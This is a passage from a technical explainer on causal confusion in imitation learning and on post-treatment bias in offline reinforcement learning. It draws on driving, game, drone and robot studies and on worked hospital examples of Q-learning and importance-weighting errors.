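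Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot reproduce the expert exactly, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally. The learned policy therefore meets no situation more than C times as often as the expert did, for some finite number C. The extra cost of behaviour cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems fall in this regime, and they propose reducing this extra cost further with a simulator and the original recordings.

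The combined driving policy, with its lagged light, is in the Goldilocks regime. It meets a hazard with the light off 12.5 times as often as the driver did (20 / 1.6). If we measure performance by the number of disagreements with the driver, u = 1, and the bound for 1,000 steps is 1,000 × 12.5 × 0.026 = 325. The policy actually disagrees 200 times, while its accuracy on the recording would suggest 26. A real car that failed to brake would soon be closer to the pedestrian than the driver ever came, which would put it in the hard regime.

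Newer theory has narrowed the conditions under which errors grow so fast. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study the case in which the learner can represent the expert's policy, as in the easy regime, but has a limited number of recordings. Earlier analyses implied that the number of recordings needed for a given total cost grows with the square of the drive's length. They show that this number grows only in proportion to the length when the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same rule at every step. Under these conditions, it does not grow at all if the total possible cost of a drive is fixed. Their proof is based on whole drives instead of single steps. A policy that has matched the expert throughout many complete drives will probably match the expert throughout the next one, however long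 it is.

This result doesn't apply to the brake-light policy, because no rule based on a noisy detector and a light can reproduce the driver exactly. For such cases, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training that adds up a separate loss for each step can, in the worst case, find a policy whose error is larger than that of the best available one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. They measure error by how far the distribution of whole sequences differs from the expert's. In simulated walking tasks, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found in *To Distill or Decide?* that the losses of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the task when the learner had less information than the expert. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the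 learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues infer that a learner's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

### Is this a causal problem or a feedback problem?

Spencer and colleagues explain these failures by feedback, where de Haan and colleagues blame mistaken causes. They argue that the learner comes to rely on inputs that predict the expert well but that its own actions will later change. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, only the previous state and action affect both the current state and the current action, and both are recorded. Behaviour cloning therefore finds the right policy if the data are unlimited and include every combination of inputs. When it fails, Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data or a model that cannot represent the expert. They repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results from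 behaviour cloning, this time with stronger optimisation and different networks, and got reasonable results. They accept that a hidden common cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

Each side is right about some versions of the driving example. Spencer and colleagues' account fits well if the detector is perfect and the light is lagged. The rule of following the detector is then right in every recorded step, while the rule of copying the light is right in only 96.8 per cent, so enough data will favour the detector. A short recording may not, because only about 32 steps in 1,000 distinguish the two rules.

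If the detector is noisy, the hazard is missing from the learner's data. The hazard is then a hidden common cause of the light and the present action, because it made the driver brake a moment ago, which switched on the light, and it makes the driver brake now. Spencer and colleagues concede this case. They would also say that the model cannot represent the expert, since they count missing information as one reason a model can't. Here the two accounts describe the same failure, and on both, more data of the same kind won't fix it. Swamy and colleagues, who include two of Spencer's co-authors, describe latching as covariate shift and also explain it in causal terms, by the difference between observing an action and intervening.

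The same-step light is harder to explain by feedback. Suppose the detector is perfect, so that following the detector and copying the light both match the driver in every step. Even unlimited data cannot distinguish the two policies, because the hazard and the light agree in every recorded step. If the learner happens to choose the light, and the engineers set that input to a constant "off" on the road, the car never brakes. This failure involves no feedback, because the policy's actions do not affect the input.

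Under Spencer and colleagues' definitions, including the light among the inputs rules out the easy regime's guarantee that more data will produce a good policy. The policy also encounters hazards with the light off, which the driver never did, so C is infinite. Deleting the light from the inputs makes the problem easy, without further help from the driver. But to know which column to delete, someone has to know that the light came on after the driver braked, and the accuracy figures do not contain that information.

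## What have driving, game and robot experiments found?

De Haan and colleagues tried to produce causal confusion in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards without falling over. The other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained an expert on each task by reinforcement learning, recorded what it did, and trained behaviour clones on the recordings.

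Each clone had two versions, trained with the same network and the same recordings. One version received a lagged effect, the expert's previous action, as part of its input. In MountainCar and Hopper, the other version received a random number instead, which kept the number of inputs the same. In the Atari games, the other version received the ordinary screen, without the symbol that showed the previous action.

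For MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how many bits of information each input carried about the expert's current action. The previous action carried 0.65 bits, while the two inputs the expert used carried 0.38 and 0.71.

All the clones made almost no errors on held-out recordings. When they controlled the task, the clones not given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The clones given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings than the other clone, but also a lower score in the game.

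MountainCar and Hopper provide the cleaner evidence, because their random-number control rules out the possibility that any extra input would have done the same harm. The Atari tests lacked the equivalent control, a random symbol on the screen. A shortage of data explains part of the result, since more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks. Spencer and colleagues' account predicts this effect of more data when the learner can see everything the expert used.

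### The same test with human players

The experts in those tests were themselves trained programs, which might repeat their actions more or less often than people do. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, repeated the Atari test with 1,160 minutes of human play in 15 games. They trained eight clones for each game and each version of the screen, and ran each clone 100 times. The average score was lower with the previous action on the screen in all 15 games, typically by about a quarter. The size of the drop varied widely:

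| Game | Ordinary screen | Previous action shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemonAttack | 733.9 | 263.2 | −64% |
| Qbert | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | −58% |
| UpNDown | 5,661.5 | 4,270.2 | −25% |
| Enduro | 318.7 | 291.0 | −9% |
| Freeway | 22.43 | 22.14 | −1% |

If the symbol made no difference, all 15 scores would fall together only about once in 33,000 experiments, though a single drop as small as the one in Enduro could be chance. Freeway is probably an exception because the player has to get a chicken across a road, and holding the joystick up nearly all the time works well, so a clone that repeats its last action is close to the right policy.

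### Driving with a record of the car's path

The symbol on the Atari screen is artificial, but many driving programs receive similar information from the car's recent path. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained clones in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, or about 58 hours, of driving by the game's navigation system. The clones received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Some also received the car's past positions, drawn on the plan, and others received a road map.

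Wang and colleagues then let each clone drive ten times, for about ten minutes each, at each of eight places that were not in the training data. If the car stopped for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention. Perplexity measures how badly a clone predicts the expert on held-out recordings, so lower is better.

| Top of the plan | Added input | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
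|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | none | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel | road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| North | none | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North | past path | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North | road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

The distances are presumably in metres. They don't convert directly into the intervention rates, probably because of how the averages combine many different drives.

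The clones predicted the expert better when they were given the past path, but they drove only about half as far between interventions. De Haan and colleagues cite the direction-of-travel figures as strong evidence that causal confusion occurs in realistic driving. The past path is a lagged effect because it shows how the car was moving and turning a moment ago.

Wang and colleagues blame overfitting to the expert's data. This can't be overfitting in the usual sense, because the clones with the past path also did better on recordings held out from training. Adding the road map, which contains no record of what the driver has just done, also made the driving worse, but by less, and it did not improve the predictions. Some of the harm from the past path may therefore come from having one more input, but only the past path improved the predictions while making the driving worse. The results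 varied a lot between drives. The collision rate with the past path was 6.49 with a standard deviation of 5.72, so the fact that both plan orientations gave the same pattern matters more than any single figure.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A clone can also infer its last action from the speedometer. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained clones in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each clone received a camera image, the car's speed, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary at the next step, because a wait at a red light lasts many steps. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so some stopped and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

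They blamed inertia when the car failed to reach its destination in time and had not tried to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds. These failures became more common as they added training data. Their figures for all timeouts, whatever the reason, show where this happened. On empty roads, the shares of drives that ran out of time were:

| Test conditions | Clone trained on 10 hours | Clone trained on 100 hours |
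|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, new weather | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town, familiar weather | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town, new weather | 4.0% | 42.0% |

In moderate traffic, timeouts in the new town and new weather rose from 6 to 28 per cent.

The speed reading alone does not explain why the cars got stuck, because a stationary car's speed is also zero in the training town, where they did not get stuck. A likely explanation is that the network could use images of familiar streets to determine when to pull away, but images of unfamiliar streets and weather were less useful, while the speed reading looked the same as in training. In the earlier example, this would be like the hazard detector becoming less accurate while the brake light remained as strong a cue as before.

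More data helped in some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, but Codevilla and colleagues found that it made the inertia problem worse. They suggest that the variety of their data grew too slowly. They recorded all of it in one town, so additional hours mostly contained more of the same driving, including more waiting at traffic lights.

Chance may also have exaggerated the jump from 4 to 42 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues trained two clones that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One crashed more often, while the other stopped more often and ran out of time. However, their separate counts of inertia failures, averaged over four training runs, also rise with the amount of data.

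The researchers say a driving network that receives a single image at a time still needs the car's speed as an input, because without it the network can't learn when to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed.

A car can also fail to restart for other reasons. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues examined a published driving program that used camera images and its route as inputs. The program sometimes stayed stopped after a red light turned green, mostly when no other vehicles were around. At other times it set off while its light was still red because oncoming traffic had started to move. Biswas and colleagues do not report how often either error occurred.

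The oncoming traffic usually moves when the driver does because both are waiting for the same traffic lights. The program's own actions have little effect on it. Biswas and colleagues also describe how another program, Transfuser, was designed to deal with getting stuck. If the car hasn't moved for 55 seconds, a separate rule makes it creep forwards unless the laser scanner detects something in front of it.

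### A drone that copies its last command

In most of these studies, the evidence that a policy relies on its own past is indirect, in that the policy does worse when given an extra input. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested directly which inputs a policy used. The policy was trained to fly a simulated drone through a forest to a goal, using about 5.5 million frames from an expert that had information the drone lacked. Its inputs included a colour and depth image, the goal, and the last velocity command sent to the drone.

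On held-out recordings, the policy's median error was 0.02 metres per second. In flight, it failed all 60 missions.

Lee then took pairs of recorded moments and swapped one input at a time between them. Swapping the previous command changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second and brought it close to what the expert did in the other moment. Swapping the image or the goal changed the output by only 0.01 metres per second. The output barely depended on the trees or the destination, which is enough to explain why the policy never completed a mission. The policy did well on the recordings because the expert's next command typically differed from the previous one by only about 0.02 metres per second.

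This is the clearest recent case of a policy coming to rely mainly on a lagged effect of its own actions. The policy had plenty of training data and was accurate on held-out recordings, so neither a small dataset nor ordinary overfitting explains the result. However, Lee trained each version only once, and all the flights were simulated.

Withholding the last command did not solve the problem. The policy instead copied the drone's measured velocity, which follows the command after a short delay. An action usually has several lagged effects, and removing one from the inputs leaves the others.

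### When a car's own speed helps

The same kind of information can be valuable to a policy that has practised driving. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared planners with and without the car's own state (its speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turning). The comparison used nuPlan, a benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities, where higher scores are better. The planner controlled one simulated car while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

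| Network | Training | Without own state | With own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | behaviour cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | behaviour cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| Simple network | practice in simulation | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The planner in the last row drove in the simulator during training and earned a reward for staying close to the human driver's path and speed. Including the car's own state raised this planner's score by almost 12 points but lowered the scores of both behaviour clones. Canevaro and colleagues add that an earlier planner, trained only on recordings like the clones, lost about 10 points when its designers included the car's own state.

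The car's state is a delayed effect of its earlier steering, braking and acceleration, but it matters for the next decision because a fast car has to brake earlier than a slow one. The benefit in the last row shows that the state information is not the problem. The two training methods differ in several other ways, including the scenarios and the amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the practice was responsible. The 1.3-point loss in the first row is too small to mean much without repeated training runs.

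Driving benchmarks have had a similar problem. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts that a planner with no camera got competitive scores on a benchmark that compared planned paths with recorded ones, using only the car's own motion, its past path and a navigation command. A later planner did not need the past path either. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out scenes in which continuing at the same velocity works well, and it scores short simulated drives instead of comparing paths. A planner given only the car's own motion is not competitive on NAVSIM.

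Recordings can expose a planner that relies on the car's past states if they contain varied driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared five planners, one of which used only those past states. That planner had the largest error on recordings and also drove worst in simulation. The paper suggests that this result differs from earlier ones because its scenes include a wider range of driving behaviour than nuScenes, a popular dataset in which most driving is straightforward. The planner had no camera input, so its failure doesn't show how a planner with both a camera and past states would behave.

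### Robot arms that know their own position

Robot arms usually receive both camera images and readings of their own position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested whether the position readings help. They used π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy built on a network that already handles images and text. They trained it on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high, and then changed the height of the table. The number of successes in 30 attempts was:

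| Inputs | 72 cm | 80 cm (trained) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and position | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Camera and position, corrected for table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Camera only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Wide-angle cameras only | 30 | 30 | 29 |

For the second row, Zhao and colleagues shifted the position reading by the change in table height so that it matched the readings from training. The robot then succeeded every time. Since the same policy could handle the images from the new heights, the position reading caused the failures in the first row.

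The arm's position is a lagged effect of its earlier movements, but this experiment doesn't test what happens when a policy's own actions change its inputs. At the trained height, the robot chose all its own movements, could see its position, and succeeded 30 times out of 30. It failed only when somebody changed the table. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the trajectories in the demonstrations. This seems right, since the policy had learned which movement goes with which position instead of locating the pen holder.

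They also collected demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm. Trained on these, the policy that received the robot's position as input succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts at 72 and 90 cm, compared with 98 per cent for the policy that did not. Both test heights lie outside the demonstrated range, so more varied data might still have helped.

An overhead camera caused a similar failure. With the table at 100 cm, a policy using only wide-angle cameras on the arm always succeeded, but one that also used an overhead camera always failed. The overhead view changes with the table's height, while the view from the arm looks much the same once the arm has moved to the right place. The policy failed because it relied on input tied to the layout it trained on, a problem that can occur whether or not the robot's actions produced that input.

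At the trained height, policies with and without the position reading performed almost the same across five tasks. This comparison favours the camera-only policies, because the cameras showed everything the tasks required. The camera-only policies also had to choose movements relative to the hand's current position. When they chose absolute positions or joint movements instead, they too failed at every new height.

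### Robots that rely on scenery

Many recent robot studies use the term causal confusion for mistakes that don't involve the effects of actions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a vision-language-action model was trained on two tasks in which visual cues always matched the spoken or written instruction. When the cue and the instruction disagreed in a later test, the model followed the cue.

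*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a two-armed robot became much worse at passing a cube from one hand to the other after a mild change in its surroundings. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues compared training methods on a benchmark of altered scenes. The best existing method they tested succeeded in about 58 per cent of attempts, and their own succeeded in 69 per cent.

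These policies, like the network that brakes for a pedestrian's shadow, can do well until somebody changes the scene. Their failures show that large pretrained models also learn shortcuts, but not that such models copy their own past actions.

### No test of the brake light itself

None of these experiments gave a policy an input caused by the action it was currently choosing. Such an input normally gets into the data through a logging mistake, and researchers who find the mistake usually correct it and retrain without measuring how much damage it did.

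A direct test would need only a small change to the Pong experiment: drawing the expert's current action on the screen instead of the previous one. During play, the experimenters would have to choose what to draw before the clone moved, and the clone's score would depend on that choice.

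## What happens to value estimates when the state includes an effect?

Offline reinforcement learning has to judge whether a different action would have turned out better, whereas behaviour cloning only has to predict what the expert will do. Many offline methods make this judgement by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy afterwards. The agent decides whether to brake by comparing Q(s, brake) with Q(s, don't brake) and taking the action with the higher value.

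This comparison makes sense only if the state would have been the same whichever action the agent took, as it is when everything in s was fixed before the action. If s includes a result of the action, the recorded cases of "s, braked" and "s, didn't brake" may come from different kinds of situation. Statisticians call a variable measured after an action, and possibly changed by it, a post-treatment variable. Comparing actions among cases that share a value of this variable can produce an error called post-treatment bias.

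### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

An invented hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. A doctor tosses a coin to decide whether to treat each one. Mildly ill patients survive with probability 0.9 whether or not they are treated. Severely ill patients survive with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.5 if not. The expected survival rate is therefore 80 per cent if everyone is treated and 70 per cent if no one is.

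Severe illness lowers blood pressure, and the treatment brings it back to normal:

| Illness | Treated | Patients | Survivors | Pressure before | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mild | yes | 250 | 225 | normal | normal |
| mild | no | 250 | 225 | normal | normal |
| severe | yes | 250 | 175 | low | normal |
| severe | no | 250 | 125 | low | low |

The learner's data contain one pressure reading, the treatment and the outcome, but not the severity. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so Q is the probability of survival. The estimates depend on which pressure reading the hospital stored as the state:

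| State | Q(s, treat) | Q(s, don't treat) |
|---|---|---|
| normal pressure before | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| low pressure before | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| normal pressure after | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| low pressure after | no patients | 0.5 |

With the earlier reading, the learner correctly finds that the treatment helps patients with low pressure and makes no difference to the rest. With the later reading, the treatment seems to reduce survival from 0.9 to 0.8 among patients with normal pressure. The learner can't compare outcomes among patients whose later reading is low, because none of them received the treatment.

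The coin toss did not prevent this error. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike, on average, before the treatment, but sorting the patients by a later reading makes them differ. In this respect, post-treatment bias is harder to avoid than the averaging error Schulam and Saria found with their simulated spring. That error disappeared when the pushes did not depend on the readings.

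Tests on new patients would not reveal the problem either. A model whose only input is whether the doctor treated the patient predicts survival with an average squared error of 0.185. Adding the later pressure reading reduces the error to 0.165, so an engineer who selected inputs by predictive accuracy would keep the reading.

### Correct averages and a wrong comparison

Every number in the table is correct as a prediction. If a treated patient has normal pressure afterwards, the chance of survival really is 0.8. The trouble starts when the learner uses these numbers to value a policy. In the record, 75 per cent of patients have normal pressure after the decision and 25 per cent have low pressure, so the usual calculation for treating no one is:

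0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

But if the hospital really treated no one, only half of the patients would have normal pressure afterwards. The calculation should be:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, traces the error to the distribution used when adjusting for a variable z. The standard formula averages over P(z), the distribution of z in the data. The correct average uses P(z | do(x)), the distribution of z if everyone received action x. The two are the same if z was determined before the action, but they generally differ if the action changes z.

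Pearl also separates two questions. One is how the patients who end up with normal pressure would fare if the hospital treated everyone. The other is how the patients who have normal pressure now would have fared under each action. A doctor choosing a treatment needs an answer to the second kind of question, which is about one fixed group of patients. The 0.8 and 0.9 in the table are answers to the first question, and they describe different groups because the treatment changes who ends up with normal pressure.

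### Blocking part of the effect

Post-treatment bias can arise in two ways, and the hospital example combines them. It is easier to see how each works on its own.

Suppose that all the patients are equally ill and that the treatment saves lives only by raising their blood pressure. Pressure returns to normal in 80 per cent of treated patients and, by chance, in 20 per cent of untreated ones. Patients with normal pressure survive with probability 0.7 and those with low pressure with probability 0.5. The overall survival rates are:

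treated: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

untreated: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54

The treatment saves 12 patients in every 100. But 70 per cent of patients with normal pressure and 50 per cent of those with low pressure survive, whether or not they had the treatment. A learner that compares treatments within each pressure level will estimate that the treatment has no effect, because the treatment works by changing pressure, which the comparison holds constant.

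*Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) calls this overadjustment bias, and its definition also covers adjusting for a stand-in for the intermediate variable. A noisy pressure gauge would therefore cause a weaker version of the same bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives a formula for linear models. If the true pressure has a correlation of 0.5 with the treatment and 0.8 with the gauge, adjusting for the gauge leaves only 43 per cent of the treatment's effect.

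### Comparing different kinds of patient

Suppose that the patients are again a mixture of mild and severe cases, but that the treatment raises blood pressure and doesn't affect survival. Half of the severe cases survive with or without it. The untreated patients with normal pressure are all mild cases, so 90 per cent of them survive. The treated patients with normal pressure are half mild and half severe, so 70 per cent survive. Among patients with normal pressure, the treatment therefore seems to reduce survival by 20 percentage points, even though it has no effect on survival.

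Here the pressure is a common result of the treatment and the illness, which causal graphs call a collider:

treatment → pressure ← severity → survival

Because treatment was assigned by coin toss, it is unrelated to severity among all patients, but the two are related among patients with normal pressure. An untreated patient in this group must be a mild case, while a treated one may be more severe.

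In the original hospital example, the benefit goes to the 250 severe patients whose pressure the treatment raises from low to normal, so no comparison within one pressure level includes it. The treatment appears harmful because these sicker patients join the treated normal-pressure group but not the untreated one.

Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known case from epidemiology that may have the same explanation. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relationship is reversed. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight. When a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, there must be another cause, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous to the baby than smoking.

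The error also appears in real randomised experiments. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed 1,234 people a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. A random half also read in the biography that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep the judge in office. They also said how liberal or conservative they thought the judge was.

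The endorsement lowered support by 0.214 points on average. Montgomery and colleagues then split the participants by how far they thought the judge's politics were from their own:

| Participants compared | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| everyone | −0.214 |
| everyone, adjusting for perceived distance | −0.057 |
| those who saw the judge as close to them | +0.257 |
| those who saw the judge as further away | −0.460 |

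The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so it changed who felt close to the judge. In the "close" group, the participants who had read about the endorsement were about one point more conservative, on a seven-point scale, than those who had not. The positive effect therefore comes at least partly from comparing more conservative people with less conservative ones.

Experimental researchers often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 46.7 per cent adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have changed.

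### What Q-learning does with the late reading

Q-learning is a standard method for estimating the values of the best available actions. For each recorded step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards:

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

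The hospital example has only one decision, so there is no next state and the estimates settle at the averages in the table. With the late reading, the estimates for normal pressure are 0.8 with treatment and 0.9 without, and the estimate for low pressure without treatment is 0.5. The record has no data for estimating Q(low, treat), so its value depends on how the engineers built the program. If the program uses a table of values that starts at zero, the value stays at zero. A simple linear model adds separate contributions from the pressure and the treatment, so it applies the same 0.1 drop in survival from treatment at low pressure, which gives 0.4. The linear model then values treating everyone at 0.7 and treating no one at 0.8, while the true values are 0.8 and 0.7.

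When the hospital uses the policy, only the pressure reading from before treatment is available. Mild cases have normal pressure, so the policy leaves them untreated. Severe cases have low pressure, and whether the policy treats them depends on the value that the data could not supply. If that value is zero or 0.4, the policy treats no one and 70 per cent of patients survive, compared with 75 per cent under the coin toss. If the engineers happened to start the table at 1, the policy would treat exactly the severe cases and 80 per cent of patients would survive, the best possible result. Such a policy could therefore pass a single test by luck.

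With more than one decision, the error spreads backwards. Suppose the hospital must first decide whether to admit each patient or send them to another hospital where 75 per cent survive. Q-learning values admission by averaging the best action values over the states that follow it in the record:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

The agent therefore recommends admission, although only 70 per cent of patients would survive under the policy it has learned for the ward. Even if the state for the admission decision contains no timing error, its value estimate is wrong because it depends on the later state's incorrect value.

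### Staying close to the recorded actions

Many offline methods avoid unrecorded actions because the value estimates for those actions are guesses. Some methods lower the value of any action that is rare in the data for that state, and others restrict the policy to actions the recorded decision-maker might have taken. These precautions are sensible when the state is correct.

In the hospital example, the record contains no treated patients with low pressure, so a cautious method will not treat anyone with low pressure, whereas a less cautious one might have done so by luck. For normal pressure, the record contains plenty of examples of both actions, with 500 treated patients and 250 untreated. Caution therefore does not prevent the method from choosing the action with the higher estimate, which is not to treat, and the policy again treats no one.

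A stronger restriction makes the policy imitate the record, so it treats two thirds of the patients with normal pressure and none of those with low pressure. On the ward, it therefore treats mild cases, which don't benefit, and leaves every severe case untreated. Survival is again 70 per cent.

The doctor treated half of the severe patients, but the late reading moved all the treated ones into the normal-pressure group, so it looks as if no severe patient was ever treated. A cautious method cannot distinguish an action that nobody tried from one whose result changed the state's label.

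### When the weights hide the problem

Engineers often check a new policy by off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well it would do from data that a different policy produced. A common method, importance weighting, counts each recorded outcome more heavily if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the old one did. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of:

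[π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × r

Here π is the new policy, and b(a | s), the behaviour probability, is the probability that the recorded decision-maker took action a in state s. Statisticians use the same quantity when the choice is between two treatments. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) defines the propensity score as the probability of receiving a particular treatment given the observed covariates (here, the patient's recorded characteristics).

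The coin toss makes b equal to 0.5 for every patient. To evaluate treating everyone, the method gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and each untreated patient a weight of zero. The 400 treated survivors count as 800 out of 1,000, which is correct.

If the engineers estimate b from the later pressure reading, they get different probabilities. Two thirds of the patients with normal pressure were treated, so b(treat | normal) = 2/3 and treated patients get a weight of 1.5. None of the patients with low pressure were treated, so b(treat | low) = 0.

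| Policy | True survival | Estimate using earlier pressure | Estimate using later pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| treat no one | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The method now ranks the worse policy first. It also estimates the value of treating no one as 0.8, which matches the Q estimates, so an engineer who used one method to check the other would become more confident in the wrong answer.

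Importance weighting requires positivity, also called overlap. For a series of treatments, *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) states that every treatment must have a probability above zero given any history of covariates and earlier treatments that can occur. To evaluate one strategy, the condition need only hold for the treatments that strategy would give. The coin toss satisfies positivity given everything that happened before it, but when the later pressure is stored as the state, the probability of treatment given low pressure is zero, so positivity fails for treating those patients.

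The average weight is a partial warning sign. It should be 1, but for treating everyone it is only 0.75, because no treated patients represent the 250 with low pressure. For treating no one, it is exactly 1 even though the estimate is wrong. Dividing by the total weight, a common correction, changes the estimate for treating everyone to 0.8, which makes the two policies appear equally good.

If the action can be inferred almost perfectly from an effect, the estimate can depend on a few cases. Suppose the treatment fails to raise the pressure of 5 of the 250 severe patients who receive it, and 2 of these 5 survive. The total number of survivors stays the same. Only 5 of the 255 patients with low pressure were treated, so b(treat | low) is about 0.02 and each of the five gets a weight of 51. The estimate for treating everyone is 0.70. If one more of the five had survived, it would have been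 0.75.

The brake light gives a simpler and more misleading result. If the light matches the brake in every frame, b is 1 for every recorded action. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on also assigns probability 1 to every recorded action, so every weight is 1. Its estimated performance therefore equals the human driver's.

Estimated behaviour probabilities near 0 or 1 are a good reason to check the timestamps, but they don't prove that anything is wrong, because a doctor who always follows the same rule also produces them. They are much stronger evidence of a problem in a randomised trial, where the true probabilities are known.

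### Why earlier actions are different

A state can still include effects of past actions, as long as they occur before the decision being evaluated. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the state in a Markov decision process as a summary of past treatments and covariates, and past treatments affect many of those covariates.

Hernán and Robins give a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV that shows the difference. Doctors decide on treatment twice, a month apart. The first decision is random. Before the second, they measure each patient's CD4 count, the number of a certain type of immune cell, and they treat 40 per cent of those with a high count and 80 per cent of those with a low one. The outcome is a health score, with higher numbers better. By construction, neither treatment affects the score:

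| First treatment | CD4 count a month later | Patients | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | high | 4,000 | 84 |
| no | low | 12,000 | 52 |
| yes | high | 8,000 | 76 |
| yes | low | 8,000 | 44 |

The CD4 count is a lagged effect of the first treatment, but a learner still needs it in the state for the second treatment because the doctors used it to choose that treatment. If we ignore the count and compare patients who had both treatments with patients who had neither, treatment appears to lower the score by 13.3 points.

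But if the state for the first decision includes the same count, treatment appears to lower the score by 8 points at both levels of the count. The count depends on the first treatment and on the patient's underlying immune health, which nobody measured, so patients who have a high count without treatment tend to be healthier than patients who needed treatment to reach it.

The correct method works backwards through the decisions. It uses the count to value the second treatment, then averages those values over the counts that follow each choice of first treatment:

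treated first: 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60

untreated first: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

Q-learning does the same kind of averaging when it uses the value of the next state, so it can handle lagged effects correctly if each variable is stored with the right decision. Moving the CD4 count one row too early creates the 8-point error, even though the measurements are unchanged.

### When adjusting for a later variable does no harm

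Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable determined after the treatment does not always introduce bias, so the popular statistical rule of adjusting only for variables fixed beforehand is too simple. One harmless type is a variable that the treatment changes but that has no other connection to the outcome. A brake light is close to this, provided that no other driver reacts to it. If the light were faulty, sometimes off during braking and sometimes on without it, comparing braking with not braking at each setting of the light would give unbiased estimates. They would be less precise, because each comparison would contain fewer cases of one of the actions. If the light never fails, each setting contains cases of only one action, so no comparison is possible. Adjusting for the blood pressure reading causes the same shortage of cases and also introduces bias.

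A variable can also come after the treatment without being affected by it. Suppose a laboratory reports a patient's blood type an hour after the treatment starts. The treatment did not change the blood type, so it is safe to use blood type when comparing treated and untreated patients, and necessary if blood type influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's survival. Hernán and Robins point out that the data cannot generally show whether a treatment affected a later variable, so deciding this requires knowledge of how the variable works.

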